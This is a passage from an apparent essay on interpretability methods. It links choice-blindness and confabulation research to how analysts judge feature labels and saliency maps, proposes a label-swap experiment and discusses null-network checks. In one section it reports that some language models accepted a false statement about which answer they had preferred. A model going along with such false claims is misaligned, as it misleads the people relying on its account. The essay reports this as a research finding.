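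If this is correct, outsiders should give the same explanations as the people who made the choices. Nisbett and Wilson report several comparisons of this kind. In one study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only after reading a version without it predicted almost the same effect, so the first group had apparently learned nothing about the description's influence by experiencing it.

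Earlier experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley had a similar result. People were less likely to help someone in distress when there were other witnesses, but they insisted that the others had not influenced them. People who only read about the experiments also expected the other witnesses to have no influence. Nisbett and Wilson report no such comparison for the stockings, so it is only a prediction that observers would have named the same qualities as the shoppers.

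Agreement between explanations is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If two researchers independently give a feature the same label, they may both be right, or they may share a theory about what a network is likely to represent. A language model trained on human writing may produce labels that fit the same theory. All three labels could leave out a cause that seems implausible, such as a word's position in an excerpt.

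Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish. A cue can also make an answer more likely without being its main cause, so a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been partly right. Most usefully for interpretability, they admit that their own predictions of which factors would matter were generally no more accurate than their subjects' reports. They discovered their mistakes only because they had varied the factors and measured the results.

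*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-examination of the stocking case, argues that sceptics have drawn the wrong lesson from it. According to the paper, introspection makes people aware of the process of deciding, but sceptics expect it to reveal the psychological causes of that process. The paper also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a decision. On this view, a shopper could be fully aware of comparing the stockings and choosing a pair, and still be mistaken about what made her choose it.

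This objection may well be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't make the shoppers' reasons any more reliable. It also gives little support to an analyst's explanations, because the analyst has no introspective access to a network and can only reason about causes from the outside.

### Swapped faces

The stocking study showed that position had influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper had given a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick that could show this for individuals. The experimenter showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these six cases, it was the face they had just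 rejected, swapped in by sleight of hand.

Participants showed signs of noticing only 46 of the 354 swaps analyzed (13%) at the time. Even with dissimilar faces and unlimited time to choose, they noticed no more than 27%. In interviews afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the faces they suspected. Counting every form of detection, participants identified at most 26% of the swaps. The interviewers also described the swap as a hypothetical experiment to participants who had shown no suspicion, and 84% of those who had missed every swap believed they would have noticed.

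Johansson and colleagues then compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices. Raters who did not know which were which scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference. The average scores were near the middle of the scale, so the similarity was probably not due to everybody giving bored, empty answers. After a swap, people were no more likely to laugh or be lost for words, and their answers were about as long. They commented on their own choice more often, typically by questioning their motives, but only in 5% of the reports on swapped faces.

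Some of the reasons could not have been true. A person who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair, a feature of the woman in the photograph he was now holding. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. Many were too general to link to one face or the other.

A listener who judged these explanations by how confident, detailed or heartfelt they sounded would accept the reasons for swapped choices about as often as the reasons for real ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also confabulate about choices they really made. Their comparison doesn't settle this, because it shows that invented reasons can sound like genuine ones but not how often people invent reasons for their real choices.

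They called the effect choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) thought nobody was continuing the research that Nisbett and Wilson had begun, and in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* they presented choice blindness as a way to revive it. Vogel counts at least 60 studies that have replicated the effect, with materials ranging from jam and tea to moral and political surveys. In one series of studies using faces and abstract patterns, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often later remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen.

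### Does silence mean that people have not noticed?

These studies usually treat a swap as unnoticed if the person says nothing about it. In 2006, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that people might notice and keep quiet. Johansson had already told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews ruled out participants merely being afraid to speak up.

Vogel gives more evidence that many people really do miss the swaps. Several studies found no link between missing them and a person's wish to please or tendency to comply. In one of Vogel's own experiments, 200 people chose between faces online, with eight swaps each. Those who got no warning missed 58% of the swaps. The others were told to expect swaps and report them, but they still missed 24%. They had no obvious motive to stay silent, so they probably did not notice. But the warning more than halved the misses, so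 much of the effect depends on whether people expect anything to go wrong.

Careful questioning also seems to reduce choice blindness. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tested people with and without an elicitation interview, in which an interviewer guides someone back through the experience of choosing. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection of swapped choices was 33% without the interview and 80% with it. People can evidently retain more about a choice than they normally use when they explain it. But going back over a choice may also strengthen the memory of it, so the 80% figure does not show what people would have known without help.

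Marchant and colleagues changed what people thought of the experimenter. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking a button, such as "Eyes" or "Mouth". One button read "I chose the other card". Three of the 15 trials contained a swap. Between the first and second swaps, most of the students saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor playing a researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. A control group saw no error.

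Before the error, the three groups detected between 11% and 15% of the swaps. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher detected it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of the control group. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly.

In the second experiment, the same actor posed as another participant and talked in the waiting room about the laboratory's reputation. Five of the 20 students who heard that it was poor detected the first swap, compared with none of the 21 who heard praise. The third experiment gave 442 people online a welcome message that made the research team sound either more or less experienced. The effect again appeared only at the first swap and was smaller.

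Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a weak internal signal that something is wrong, and that people speak up only if the signal passes a threshold, which is higher for those who trust the experimenter. In the second and third experiments, participants who expected incompetence also reported slightly more swaps where there had been none, which fits a lower threshold. Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully determine whether the threshold is for believing that there was an error or for mentioning it.

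### Pupils and later recall

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether people notice a swapped choice separately from whether they report it. In their first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair they thought had been rated more beautiful. In 16 of the trials they also had to explain their choice, and in eight of these the computer showed them the photograph they had rejected. Each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before they spoke, while a camera measured the size of one pupil, which widens when a person is surprised.

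At the end, the experimenters asked the participants whether they had noticed anything special, and then told them about the swaps. The participants filled in a questionnaire and were shown all 30 pairs on a sheet in a new order, where they marked those they thought had involved a swap.

Participants reported 56.4% of the 328 swaps at the time, and 92.1% either then or on the sheet. They never reported 7%, and the remaining few were too ambiguous to classify. Each person wrongly marked fewer than one pair on average, so they were not just marking pairs freely. Only 10 of the 41 people spoke up at the first swap, but 31 later picked it out.

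The pupil measurements, usable for 35 people, supported the same conclusion. Pupils were wider during swaps than during ordinary trials, whether or not the person reported the swap at the time. A simple rule based only on pupil size could distinguish swaps from ordinary trials with 65.5% accuracy, but it could not distinguish reported swaps from unreported ones better than chance. Participants seem to have been surprised about equally often whether or not they reported the swap.

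Many of them also gave ordinary reasons for their silence. Most of those who had reported only some of the swaps said they had at first suspected a wrong key press or a program fault. Of the ten who never spoke up, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. The first two swaps visibly startled one participant, who exclaimed "Huh? I did not choose that" and then calmly explained why the photograph had been the better choice.

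The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, which are closer to those in the original study. The 23 participants reported 59.8% of 184 swaps when they happened, about the same as in the first experiment, but their later recall was much weaker. The table compares both experiments with the original study. The last two figures for Johansson and colleagues follow from their upper limit of 26% for all forms of detection.

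| Experiment | Swaps | Reported at the time | Share of silent swaps identified later | Never identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces on cards | 354 | 13% | at most about 15% | at least 74% |
| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 328 | 56.4% | 83% | 7% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces on a screen | 184 | 59.8% | 29% | 26% |

People can notice a swap and later forget which face was involved. In the second experiment, participants later picked out only 52.7% of the swaps they had pointed out during the task. Their pupils also widened on swaps they never reported. The test on the sheet may therefore have underestimated how many swaps people noticed.

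It could also have overestimated the number, because participants already knew about the swaps when they saw the sheet. Someone who remembered explaining a photograph of a lake, and now saw that the one beside it was obviously more appealing, could work out that the computer had switched them. Grassi and colleagues accept that such inferences may have affected the results. After being told about the swaps, every participant who answered the question claimed to have noticed them, but they may have been embarrassed to admit otherwise.

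Another concern is that each person saw eight swaps, compared with three in the original study, and someone who notices one will start looking for more. For this reason, Johansson and colleagues discarded all trials after a person's first detection in one of their analyses. Reporting rose over the course of both of Grassi's experiments, which suggests that people started looking for swaps there too. The first swap is a fairer comparison, and 24% of people reported it, which is not so far from the 13% in the original.

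The pupil evidence is weakest for the swaps that matter most, those that people never reported, either at the time or later. In the first experiment, pupils did not widen reliably on these swaps, but there were only 16 usable recordings, from 11 people, so this result is weak evidence either way. Wider pupils may also reflect mental effort or a conflict that the person is not aware of. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues preferred this kind of explanation in an earlier pupil study. Grassi and colleagues cite that study as showing wider pupils even on unreported swaps, but Vogel, whose thesis advisers included Pärnamets, cites it as showing very little difference between unreported swaps and ordinary trials, and takes this as evidence that people had not noticed.

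Grassi and colleagues make a strong case that many participants in their experiments who didn't report a swap had still noticed something. They estimate that this happened in 135 of the 206 unreported swaps (65.5%) across the two experiments. They suspect that it also happens in the card version, where people may be reluctant to accuse the experimenter of a trick, but they acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to it.

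The original figures give some reason for doubt. If people in the original study had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report and remembered them afterwards, the total detection rate would have been about 70% instead of 26%. Some of the gap may exist because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, and some because the original procedure let people sort through the photographs only if they first said they had noticed something. A good card trick also gives people strong evidence that they chose the picture in their hand, so some may briefly have sensed a mismatch and then concluded that they had misremembered.

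### Missing a mismatch and explaining it anyway

A person who explains the wrong picture may have missed the swap, or may have noticed it and given reasons anyway to be cooperative. Only a sincere explanation counts as confabulation in the sense used here, so the person must have missed the swap or come to believe that they chose the picture.

Eight of the ten people who never spoke up in Grassi's first experiment said they had made up reasons for a picture they knew they had not chosen. Nisbett and Wilson would advise some caution here, because these people were explaining their own behaviour after the event, and the questionnaire offered them this explanation as an option. Still, the ten later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps, which would be surprising if they had noticed nothing.

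The same uncertainty arises whenever people accept a swap without comment, including when experimenters reverse the recorded preferences of people who rate AI-written text. It also applies to researchers who label features. An analyst may see that several excerpts do not fit a label but write it anyway, because the task calls for a label or because the tool that selected the excerpts seems trustworthy. Making it easy to answer "no clear pattern" could help that analyst report the problem, but it would not help an analyst who had not noticed any misfit.

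## Do people notice when an explanation of a model is wrong?

Analysts never had introspective access to a neural network, so experiments on introspection cannot show that they lack an ability they should have. But if Nisbett and Wilson are right, people explain their own choices by asking what would plausibly cause them, and an analyst who reads forty excerpts and names a feature is probably doing something similar.

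Analysts have better ways of checking than the participants in these experiments. A shopper can't choose the stockings again in a different order without remembering the first time, but a researcher can run a network on the same sentence as often as necessary, change one word and see whether the feature still fires. However, someone holding the wrong photograph may feel that something isn't right, while an analyst reading a wrong feature label won't feel this unless they remember what they wrote or see that the label doesn't fit the excerpts.

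### Swapped answers from a chatbot

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice blindness experiment to a task used in training chatbots. Companies often pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model towards the kind they prefer. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them 20 pairs from a public collection of such comparisons. They chose the answer they thought was better in each pair, and on half of the trials they then had to write down why.

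On four of the 20 trials, the page that asked participants for a reason showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their choice. The other answer and the letters A and B were no longer on the screen. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. When they didn't object, their reasons were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write.

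Wu also used four language models to sort the reasons by which answer each one described. The models were not told whether the participant had objected, and further checks corrected some of their decisions.

| What the written reason referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
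| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

The third row contains the clearest cases of confabulation. One participant preferred an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then displayed a different answer, that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant called this "specific and accurate" and cited the claim about brightness as the reason for choosing it.

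But these 42 reasons make up less than a quarter of the 182 that came without an objection. In 69 cases, people gave reasons for their original choice despite the swap. Wu thinks this suggests that they implicitly remembered the original answer. They may also have settled on a reason while choosing and typed it without rereading the page. The vague reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", would suit almost any answer, so they don't show what the person was thinking. So the 91% figure measures how often people said nothing about a swap, and the rate of confabulation could be much lower.

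Nine people who never objected had noticed the swapping and described it afterwards in a questionnaire. This raises the same dispute as the experiments with faces, over people who notice a swap but don't report it at the time.

The task also gave people little reason to care. The answers were short, the choice had no consequences, and participants agreed with the preferences already recorded in the collection only 56% of the time, so many of their own preferences may have been weak. The web page rejected reasons that were too short or repetitive, so participants who suspected a fault still had to write something. None of them took part as an expert, and unlike a researcher with a wrong label, they had no evidence that contradicted what they were defending.

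Language models now write most feature labels, so Wu's second experiment is also relevant. Fifteen models, all now at least a year old, compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Their earlier explanations were still in their input. When Wu had the models first reply with only a letter, so that there was no explanation in the input, four accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

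### Explanations that contain no information

Other researchers have tested whether people act differently when given a false or empty explanation of a model. Many of these experiments date from around 2020. They mostly used attributions for small models or image classifiers, and none involved labels for a network's internal features.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most of them saw a network's guess, and three groups of about 83 people each also saw a saliency map. One group's maps came from the network that made the guess, and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. Another group's maps came from a different network, trained on photographs with misleading backgrounds. The last group's maps were bright patches placed at random near the edge of the picture.

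Participants rated the faithful maps 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, the misleading ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Their guesses were off by an average of 8.0 years with faithful maps, 8.5 with misleading ones and 8.7 with random ones, compared with 8.4 for people who saw the network's guess without a map. These differences in error were not statistically significant. Random maps also didn't significantly reduce how closely people followed the network, although the data don't rule out an effect of up to about a year and a half.

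Participants' comments suggest that people can tell a real saliency map from a random one. One participant described the highlights as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the network had done a poor job of finding the face, but went along with its guesses because the ages sounded about right. This was sensible, since the guesses came from a good network whatever the map looked like. The rating is also hard to interpret because it combined how easy a map was to understand with how reasonable it was, and a random patch can be easy to understand without being reasonable.

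In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 crowd workers bar charts of how much each input, such as the number of bedrooms, mattered to models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. In each of ten trials, the workers compared two models and picked the one they thought would be more accurate. Some charts displayed the weights of ridge and lasso regression, two simple kinds of model. Others displayed results from SHAP, a popular attribution method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Placebo charts displayed random numbers instead. The data also came in a sparse version with eight extra inputs, most of them categories.

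| Source of the chart | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

People with random charts did as well overall as people with real charts of the simple models. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the random-chart group picked whichever model had the smaller error on the example in front of them, despite instructions not to. This rule gives the right answer in five of the ten dense comparisons and six of the ten sparse ones, very close to the group's actual scores. If so, they largely ignored the random charts, as they should have. We can't tell from the experiment whether they recognized the charts as meaningless, but it shows why an explanation needs a placebo for comparison. Without the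 random charts, a score of 60% on the sparse data might have looked like evidence of understanding.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found a sharper contrast between what people learned from explanations and how satisfied they were with them. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age at which to claim a US Social Security pension. After each practice case, one group read an explanation with useful information, another read a text that sounded like an explanation but added nothing, and a third read neither. In a later test without help, the group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations. The advantage of useful explanations over none was less certain, because it was significant for bonus payments (p = 0.04) but not for the size of errors (p = 0.07).

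*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions, and suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. If the explanations lowered their scores, at least some of these people must have relied on them.

The same problem may affect language models that judge explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) collected 2,730 judgments from two such models about forecasts of a household's electricity use. Fluent written explanations of the forecasts raised the judges' confidence but didn't make them more accurate on any of five tasks. A placebo test indicated that the confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. When the inputs to a forecast were abnormal, the explanations made the judges less likely to flag it as unreliable.

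### Naming a rule from bad evidence

Rating an explanation is different from labelling a feature, because a labeller has to say what the network is doing. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the labelling task in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes according to a local peak or trough. A highlighted region, similar to a saliency map, supposedly marked the part of the line the AI had used. It overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

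Each person predicted the AI's decisions in 20 practice trials, seeing the right answer after each one, and then in 20 test trials without answers. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI had used. The researchers had built the AI's rule, so they could check every description against it.

| Overlap with the true region | People | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern | Named a wrong pattern | Named no pattern |
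|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Guessing would give 50% correct predictions, so people with the two worst kinds of highlighting had learned almost nothing useful. They should have noticed this from the answers during practice. Even so, 35 of the 48 people in the 55% group (73%) named a pattern, compared with 45 of the 51 people (88%) who saw the true region. The share of named patterns that were right fell much further, from 31% to 6%. In the 55% group, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the 100% group.

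These people weren't necessarily making things up. The poorer highlighting sometimes covered other characteristics of the line, such as a trend, so a person could accurately describe what was highlighted and still be wrong about the AI. They were also asked for a pattern, which made it awkward to answer that they had found none. People who label features face a similar pressure when they are required to give a label.

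People who predicted well didn't always describe the pattern correctly either. In the group that saw the true region, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly. Of those, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Baer and colleagues point out that some may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. So even when a researcher can guess when a feature will fire, the label they write for it may be wrong.

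People can also draw a false conclusion from an accurate explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four accurate explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease. One was a chart of how the prediction would change if two of a patient's measurements changed. Many people wrongly thought the chart also contained information about how important those measurements were.

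85% of participants correctly answered a question about something this chart showed. No more than 39% answered correctly about information that an explanation left out, for any of the four kinds of explanation. For two of the four kinds, people who read too much into the explanation were significantly more confident than people who recognized its limits. Researchers make a similar mistake when they treat a correct account of when a feature is active as evidence of what the model uses it for.

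### Data scientists and their tools

Most of these participants had no training in machine learning. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use interpretability tools. The participants worked with US census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had prepared the data and questions to raise six common problems. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart of age against income.

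Four of the 11 people raised a concern about the ages, and the group identified an average of 2.5 of the six problems. One person said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The group rated its confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The team then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw normal charts of which inputs mattered most to the model. The other half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable. But they rated the explanations about as reasonable as the other group did, were no more likely to voice suspicions about the tools, and considered the model about as ready for use.

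Some of them evidently noticed that something was wrong but blamed the model instead of the chart. That would have been reasonable if the chart had been accurate, because a model that relied mainly on trivial inputs would be a bad model. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake if they see a strange label and conclude that the network is strange, when the label is wrong.

Others found the rearranged charts convincing. One person said the charts linked high income to a college education, full-time private-sector work, marriage and being white, which "makes actual sense". Many participants may not have understood the charts well enough to question them. Only 2% to 6% could accurately explain what the scores measured, depending on the type of chart.

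Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But experience correlated only weakly with lower confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27). One person with four years of experience saw no "red flags" in a rearranged chart.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested whether genuine explanations help experienced people. Their 119 participants, including 22 machine learning researchers, each answered five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data. A control group of 25 worked in an ordinary programming notebook, while the others each had one of four interpretability tools.

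The control group answered 59% of the questions correctly and took about 20 minutes. The groups with tools averaged between 41% and 44% and took three to five minutes. Sixty percent of the answers chosen by the groups with tools were ones the researchers had designed to look plausible, which might or might not be correct, compared with 39% in the control group. Prior experience didn't predict who would choose a plausible answer.

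Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, which means accepting the first answer that seems good enough. People in the control group read more documentation and wrote more of their own code, so they had to examine the data themselves. The groups were small, and tempting wrong answers may have made the tools look worse than they would in normal work. But a web page that lists a feature's top-activating examples beside a ready-made label could easily encourage satisficing too.

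Some evidence suggests that people do better if they commit to an answer first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the model greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

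In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula followed this mistake more closely than people who couldn't, although the formula showed where the extra money came from. In the third, everyone wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with the formula then corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with detail and distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. Similarly, someone who labels features could predict what a feature will do on a new text before looking at its activations.

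### A swap test for feature labels

Apparently, no one has published an experiment in which interpretability researchers defended feature labels that had been secretly swapped. The crowd workers in Wu's study defended preferences, and the data scientists in the 2020 survey judged charts that other people had made. A direct test would need researchers to defend labels they believed were their own.

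The experiment could have two sessions. In the first, each researcher would label about 25 features from excerpts, or answer "no clear pattern", and rate their confidence in each label. In the second, a day or so later, they would see their labels beside excerpts and explain why each label was right. Most of the pairs would be genuine, but in a few the experimenters would have changed either the label or the excerpts.

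Swapping the label and swapping the excerpts would test different abilities. A researcher shown someone else's label has to remember writing a different one, and after 25 features an honest person might have forgotten. If the label is the researcher's own but the excerpts come from another feature, the mismatch is on the screen and memory matters less. Swapping the excerpts would therefore better test whether researchers check labels against evidence.

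The experimenters would also need to vary how obvious the mismatch was. Almost anyone would notice a label about football beside excerpts from tax law, but the same label beside excerpts about rugby would be harder to reject. They should test every swapped pair in advance, using near-miss negatives, to make sure the swapped label is wrong. Otherwise a researcher might accept it because it was better than the original.

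Experiments on choice blindness suggest a way to measure whether people notice a wrong explanation. Every trial should include a button marked "this label does not fit", so that researchers can object without accusing the experimenter of a trick. Afterwards, an interviewer could ask whether anything had seemed odd, then whether any label had failed to match its excerpts, and finally whether any label or excerpt had changed since the day before. The interviewer would then reveal that some pairs had been swapped and ask the researcher to pick them out from a list that also included genuine pairs. The genuine pairs would show how often people claim to have noticed a swap that never happened.

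People who don't know which pairs are genuine could sort the written defences the way Wu sorted reasons. A defence that relies on details of the substituted excerpts would be the strongest evidence of confabulation. One that cites the original excerpts would suggest that the researcher was working from memory, and a vague one would reveal little. The main result would compare how often researchers defend genuine pairs (the rate t in the acceptance-rate criterion) with how often they defend swapped ones (the rate f).

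Few people do this work, so the estimate would be rough. Suppose 30 researchers see four swaps each. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, and if the correlation between them is 0.3, the 120 answers carry about as much information as 120 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 63 independent ones. A detection rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Using only each person's first swap, before they become suspicious, would raise the margin to about 18 points. That would still be precise enough to tell whether researchers miss most swaps or catch nearly all of them.

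Many interpretability researchers may already know about choice blindness, and news of the trick could spread quickly through a small field. The experimenters could address this by warning half of the participants that some pairs would be wrong. Warned researchers would probably be more alert than in ordinary work, so any swaps they missed would be especially strong evidence that researchers overlook wrong explanations.

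Showing the same pairs to researchers who hadn't written the labels would also be useful. If authors defended mismatched labels more often than outsiders, the likely cause would be attachment to their own work, and independent checking might solve much of the problem. If both groups defended them equally often, asking a colleague who finds the same explanations plausible would do little to catch wrong labels.

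## Do methods yield convincing stories about untrained networks?

Researchers can estimate f, the rate at which false labels are accepted, by repeating a whole analysis on a null network, usually a copy of the original with random weights. This copy is untrained, so any account of what it has learned is false. If the analysis produces such accounts as readily for the copy as for the trained network, their quality is not evidence of learning.

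### A dead fish in a brain scanner

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from neuroscience. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling.

A typical scan of this type divides the space inside the scanner into about 130,000 small blocks, called voxels, and software tests each one for a change in signal while the photographs are showing. At a threshold of p < 0.001, chance alone should produce about 130 false positives. The salmon had a cluster of active voxels in its brain cavity and another in its spinal column. When the team corrected for the number of tests, neither cluster remained, even at much more lenient thresholds.

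Every major software package already offered the correction. But in the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 67 had not used it. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used it. Many of the uncorrected findings may have been real, but a reader could not have distinguished them from the salmon's results by looking at the coloured patches.

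### Thousands of features, thousands of tests

Feature dictionaries pose the same problem. Suppose a researcher tests 32,000 features for a link with positive or negative sentiment and accepts any result that is significant at the 5% level. If none of the features has a link, about 32,000 × 0.05 = 1,600 will pass anyway. If 400 do have a link and the test detects 320 of those, about 1,580 others will pass by chance, so only about one in six of the features that pass will be real. Someone who then reads the excerpts for the strongest results may well find something plausible to say about each.

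The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 32,000 features it would require p < 0.0000016, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% but can miss many real links. A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. At a rate of 10%, a researcher who reports 100 features should expect no more than about ten false alarms.

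Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls this rate with a method called knockoffs. The method gives each feature an artificial partner, its knockoff, which has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but which the program generates without looking at the sentiment of any text. A classifier then tries to predict sentiment from the real features and the knockoffs together. Each feature's score is the size of the weight the classifier puts on it minus the size of the weight on its knockoff:

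W = |β_real| − |β_knockoff|

If a feature has no link with sentiment, the classifier is as likely to prefer the knockoff as the real feature, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method uses the lowest threshold τ at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −τ) / (number of features with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

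Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on a small language model. The method needs more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active features. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. For the ratio to stay below 0.1, at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so it does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features represent noise or spurious correlations. The method's guarantee also depends on how well a bell-shaped distribution describes the features, and sparse features are often exactly zero.

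More fundamentally, the knockoffs test only for an association with sentiment. A feature that fired on the word "awful" would probably pass, and should, even if it came from a network with random weights. Corrections for multiple testing remove patterns that arose by chance, but they don't show whether the network learned the patterns that remain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of both problems. The researchers randomized all the weights of BERT, a widely studied language model, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. At several layers, some of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with the sentences' sentiment at p < 0.05. The researchers did not correct for multiple tests, to illustrate the problem, and they expect that a correction would remove these correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations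 predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen in training.

### Random directions and saliency maps

Researchers compared features with random alternatives long before sparse autoencoders. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues studied networks including one trained to recognise handwritten digits. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single neuron and saw that these had something in common, such as a rounded stroke at the upper left. The images they collected for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons in a layer, also had something in common, and the team judged these directions "similarly interpretable".

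These networks were trained, so the result does not show that an untrained network would do as well. The comparison with random directions tests a different claim, that single neurons are the network's natural units. If a random mixture of neurons yields an equally good theme, finding a theme for one neuron does not show that the neuron is special.

Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection* (2017). They took a layer f of AlexNet, a network trained here to recognise places, and applied a random rotation Q, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rest of the network, g, can undo the rotation before it does anything else:

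g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x))

The rotated network therefore gives exactly the same outputs, but the extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that its units matched significantly fewer visual concepts. If all directions were equally interpretable, the number should have stayed the same. For most concepts, the best single neuron was also a better match than the best random mixture.

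The two teams used different networks and judged interpretability differently. Szegedy and colleagues looked for a theme in each set of images, while Bau and colleagues measured how well each unit matched concepts from a fixed list. A theme is easier to find when people can choose it after seeing the images, which may be why random directions did so well in the Szegedy study.

A year later, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared trained and random networks directly. In their first test, they replaced the weights of an image classifier with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and drew a new saliency map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new images, because it had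 learned no connection between pictures and labels.

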